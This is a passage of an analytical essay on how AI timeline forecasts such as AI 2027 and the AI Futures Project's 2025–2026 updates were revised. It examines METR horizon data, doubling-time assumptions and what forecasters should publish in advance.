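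With the code corrected, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better and the exponential worse. The team describes this as luck, since it had not run the check before publishing. The team also gives less weight to the oldest systems, because METR measured them on a different kind of task. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting model should match past data, and considers titotal's standard too strict in several places. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response, reports that its author had already set the probability of accelerating growth to about zero when experimenting with the code.

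The team's broader defence is that people have to act on some view of the future, and that judgement combined with a model is better than judgement alone. This is a good reason to publish such a model, but it does not make the dates more certain. The median moved by more than two years when critics corrected it, so it was not precise to within a few months.

### Updating by rule and changing the forecast

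Forecasts have to change as results arrive, but some changes are easier to evaluate than others. If a forecaster adds new systems to the data and refits the same curve by the same procedure, the forecast changes only because of the new data. Anyone can apply that procedure to earlier dates and see how well it would have done. If the forecaster changes the formula, the old formula's errors no longer show how accurate the new one is. Changing the target, or the threshold used to represent it, can also turn a miss into a hit. The forecaster makes these changes after seeing how the last forecast turned out, so they are further analysis choices that no model-selection criterion counts.

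Changing a model's formula can affect its forecast more than the data does. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, and the team attributes most of the difference to better modelling. Of a five-year delay for the superhuman coder, the team attributes about two years to a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, and about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to counting the computing power that experiments need, and to updated parameters. This breakdown lets readers accept some of the changes and reject others.

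The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved the dates back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the revision came from new data, as the team adopted METR's new task suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

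A simplified calculation can divide the shift between these causes, which the update does not do. It starts from METR's 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, uses a d of 0.92 and a working year of 2,000 hours, and leaves out everything else in the model.

| Current doubling time | Required horizon | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | October 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | June 2029 |
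| 4 months | 3 years | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | July 2028 |

The first and last rows happen to fall close to Kokotajlo's published medians. The shorter requirement accounts for about three of the 15 months between them, and the faster doubling time accounts for the rest. If d were 1, the last doublings would each take as long as the first, and the shorter requirement would move the forecast six to nine months earlier.

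Kokotajlo was still forecasting the same milestone, an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers. The required horizon is a parameter linking METR's measurements to that milestone, but no data can determine it until the milestone arrives. Opus 4.6 also influenced the forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through the impression it made. Using the impression is legitimate if Opus 4.6 was more useful than other systems with the same horizon would be, but it is double counting if the system was impressive only because its horizon was long.

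He had announced part of the revision in advance. In December he wrote that he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, and that he would expect the milestone sooner if horizons kept growing at their current pace or faster. He was also unsure what horizon was required, asking whether a month was enough or 100 years were necessary, but he gave no rule for changing it. The two forecasters' remaining disagreement also comes largely from judgment rather than data. According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest difference beyond the model's parameters is Kokotajlo's intuition that current progress in coding leads to full automation in 2027 or 2028.

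In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on d by adding two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. The model mixes the results of the three methods using weights that each forecaster chooses. This is a weighted forecast of the kind described above, except that the weights come from judgement, because there is no actual arrival date yet to score them against.

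A simple version of the coding method has three parameters. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The wait would be 13 months if the current speed-up were fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and 44 months if it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

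The three methods gave similar dates, which the team finds mildly encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would give, because the same people set the parameters of all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at the results before setting the parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple coding model's results before he chose his parameters for it.

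The August update also clarified that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier publications had left unclear whether the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The new condition makes the forecast easier to reason about but harder to score, because if a date is missed after a pause or a new law, it may be unclear whether the miss counts against the forecast.

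The project also compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario, which serves as a forecast published in advance. In April it estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. Between those estimates, the project dropped some older predictions from the comparison and changed how it scored the effect of AI on research, so the higher figure does not reflect faster progress alone.

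### What to publish beforehand

A forecast is easiest to judge when the forecaster publishes the procedure along with the predicted date. For a capability trend, the procedure includes the version of the task suite, the rule for which systems to include, and the treatment of results above the suite's ceiling. It also includes the candidate curve shapes, the error scale, the priors, and the rule for changing the weights when new results arrive. Someone else can then update the forecast without asking the forecaster.

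A forecast should define its milestone in terms an outsider can check and give a range for any threshold used as a proxy for it. If Kokotajlo had published a distribution for the required horizon that covered both one year and three years, and had said what evidence would shift it, readers could have worked out much of the April revision themselves. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown should also specify which events would violate that assumption and how the forecast will be scored if they happen.

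A distant forecast should also come with intermediate predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate predictions would have been better. Those predictions should include uncertainty intervals and be set for dates when the rival curves differ by more than the measurement error. In the table for d, the curves for 0.92 and 1 are only 0.3 doublings apart after one year, so a result then could not favour either. After two years they are 1.8 doublings apart, and a few good measurements could begin to distinguish them.

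When a forecaster changes the formula, it is most useful to publish the forecast the old formula gives with the new data, and then the effect of each change in turn. Continuing to run the old formula for another year or two would show whether the changes improved the forecasts.
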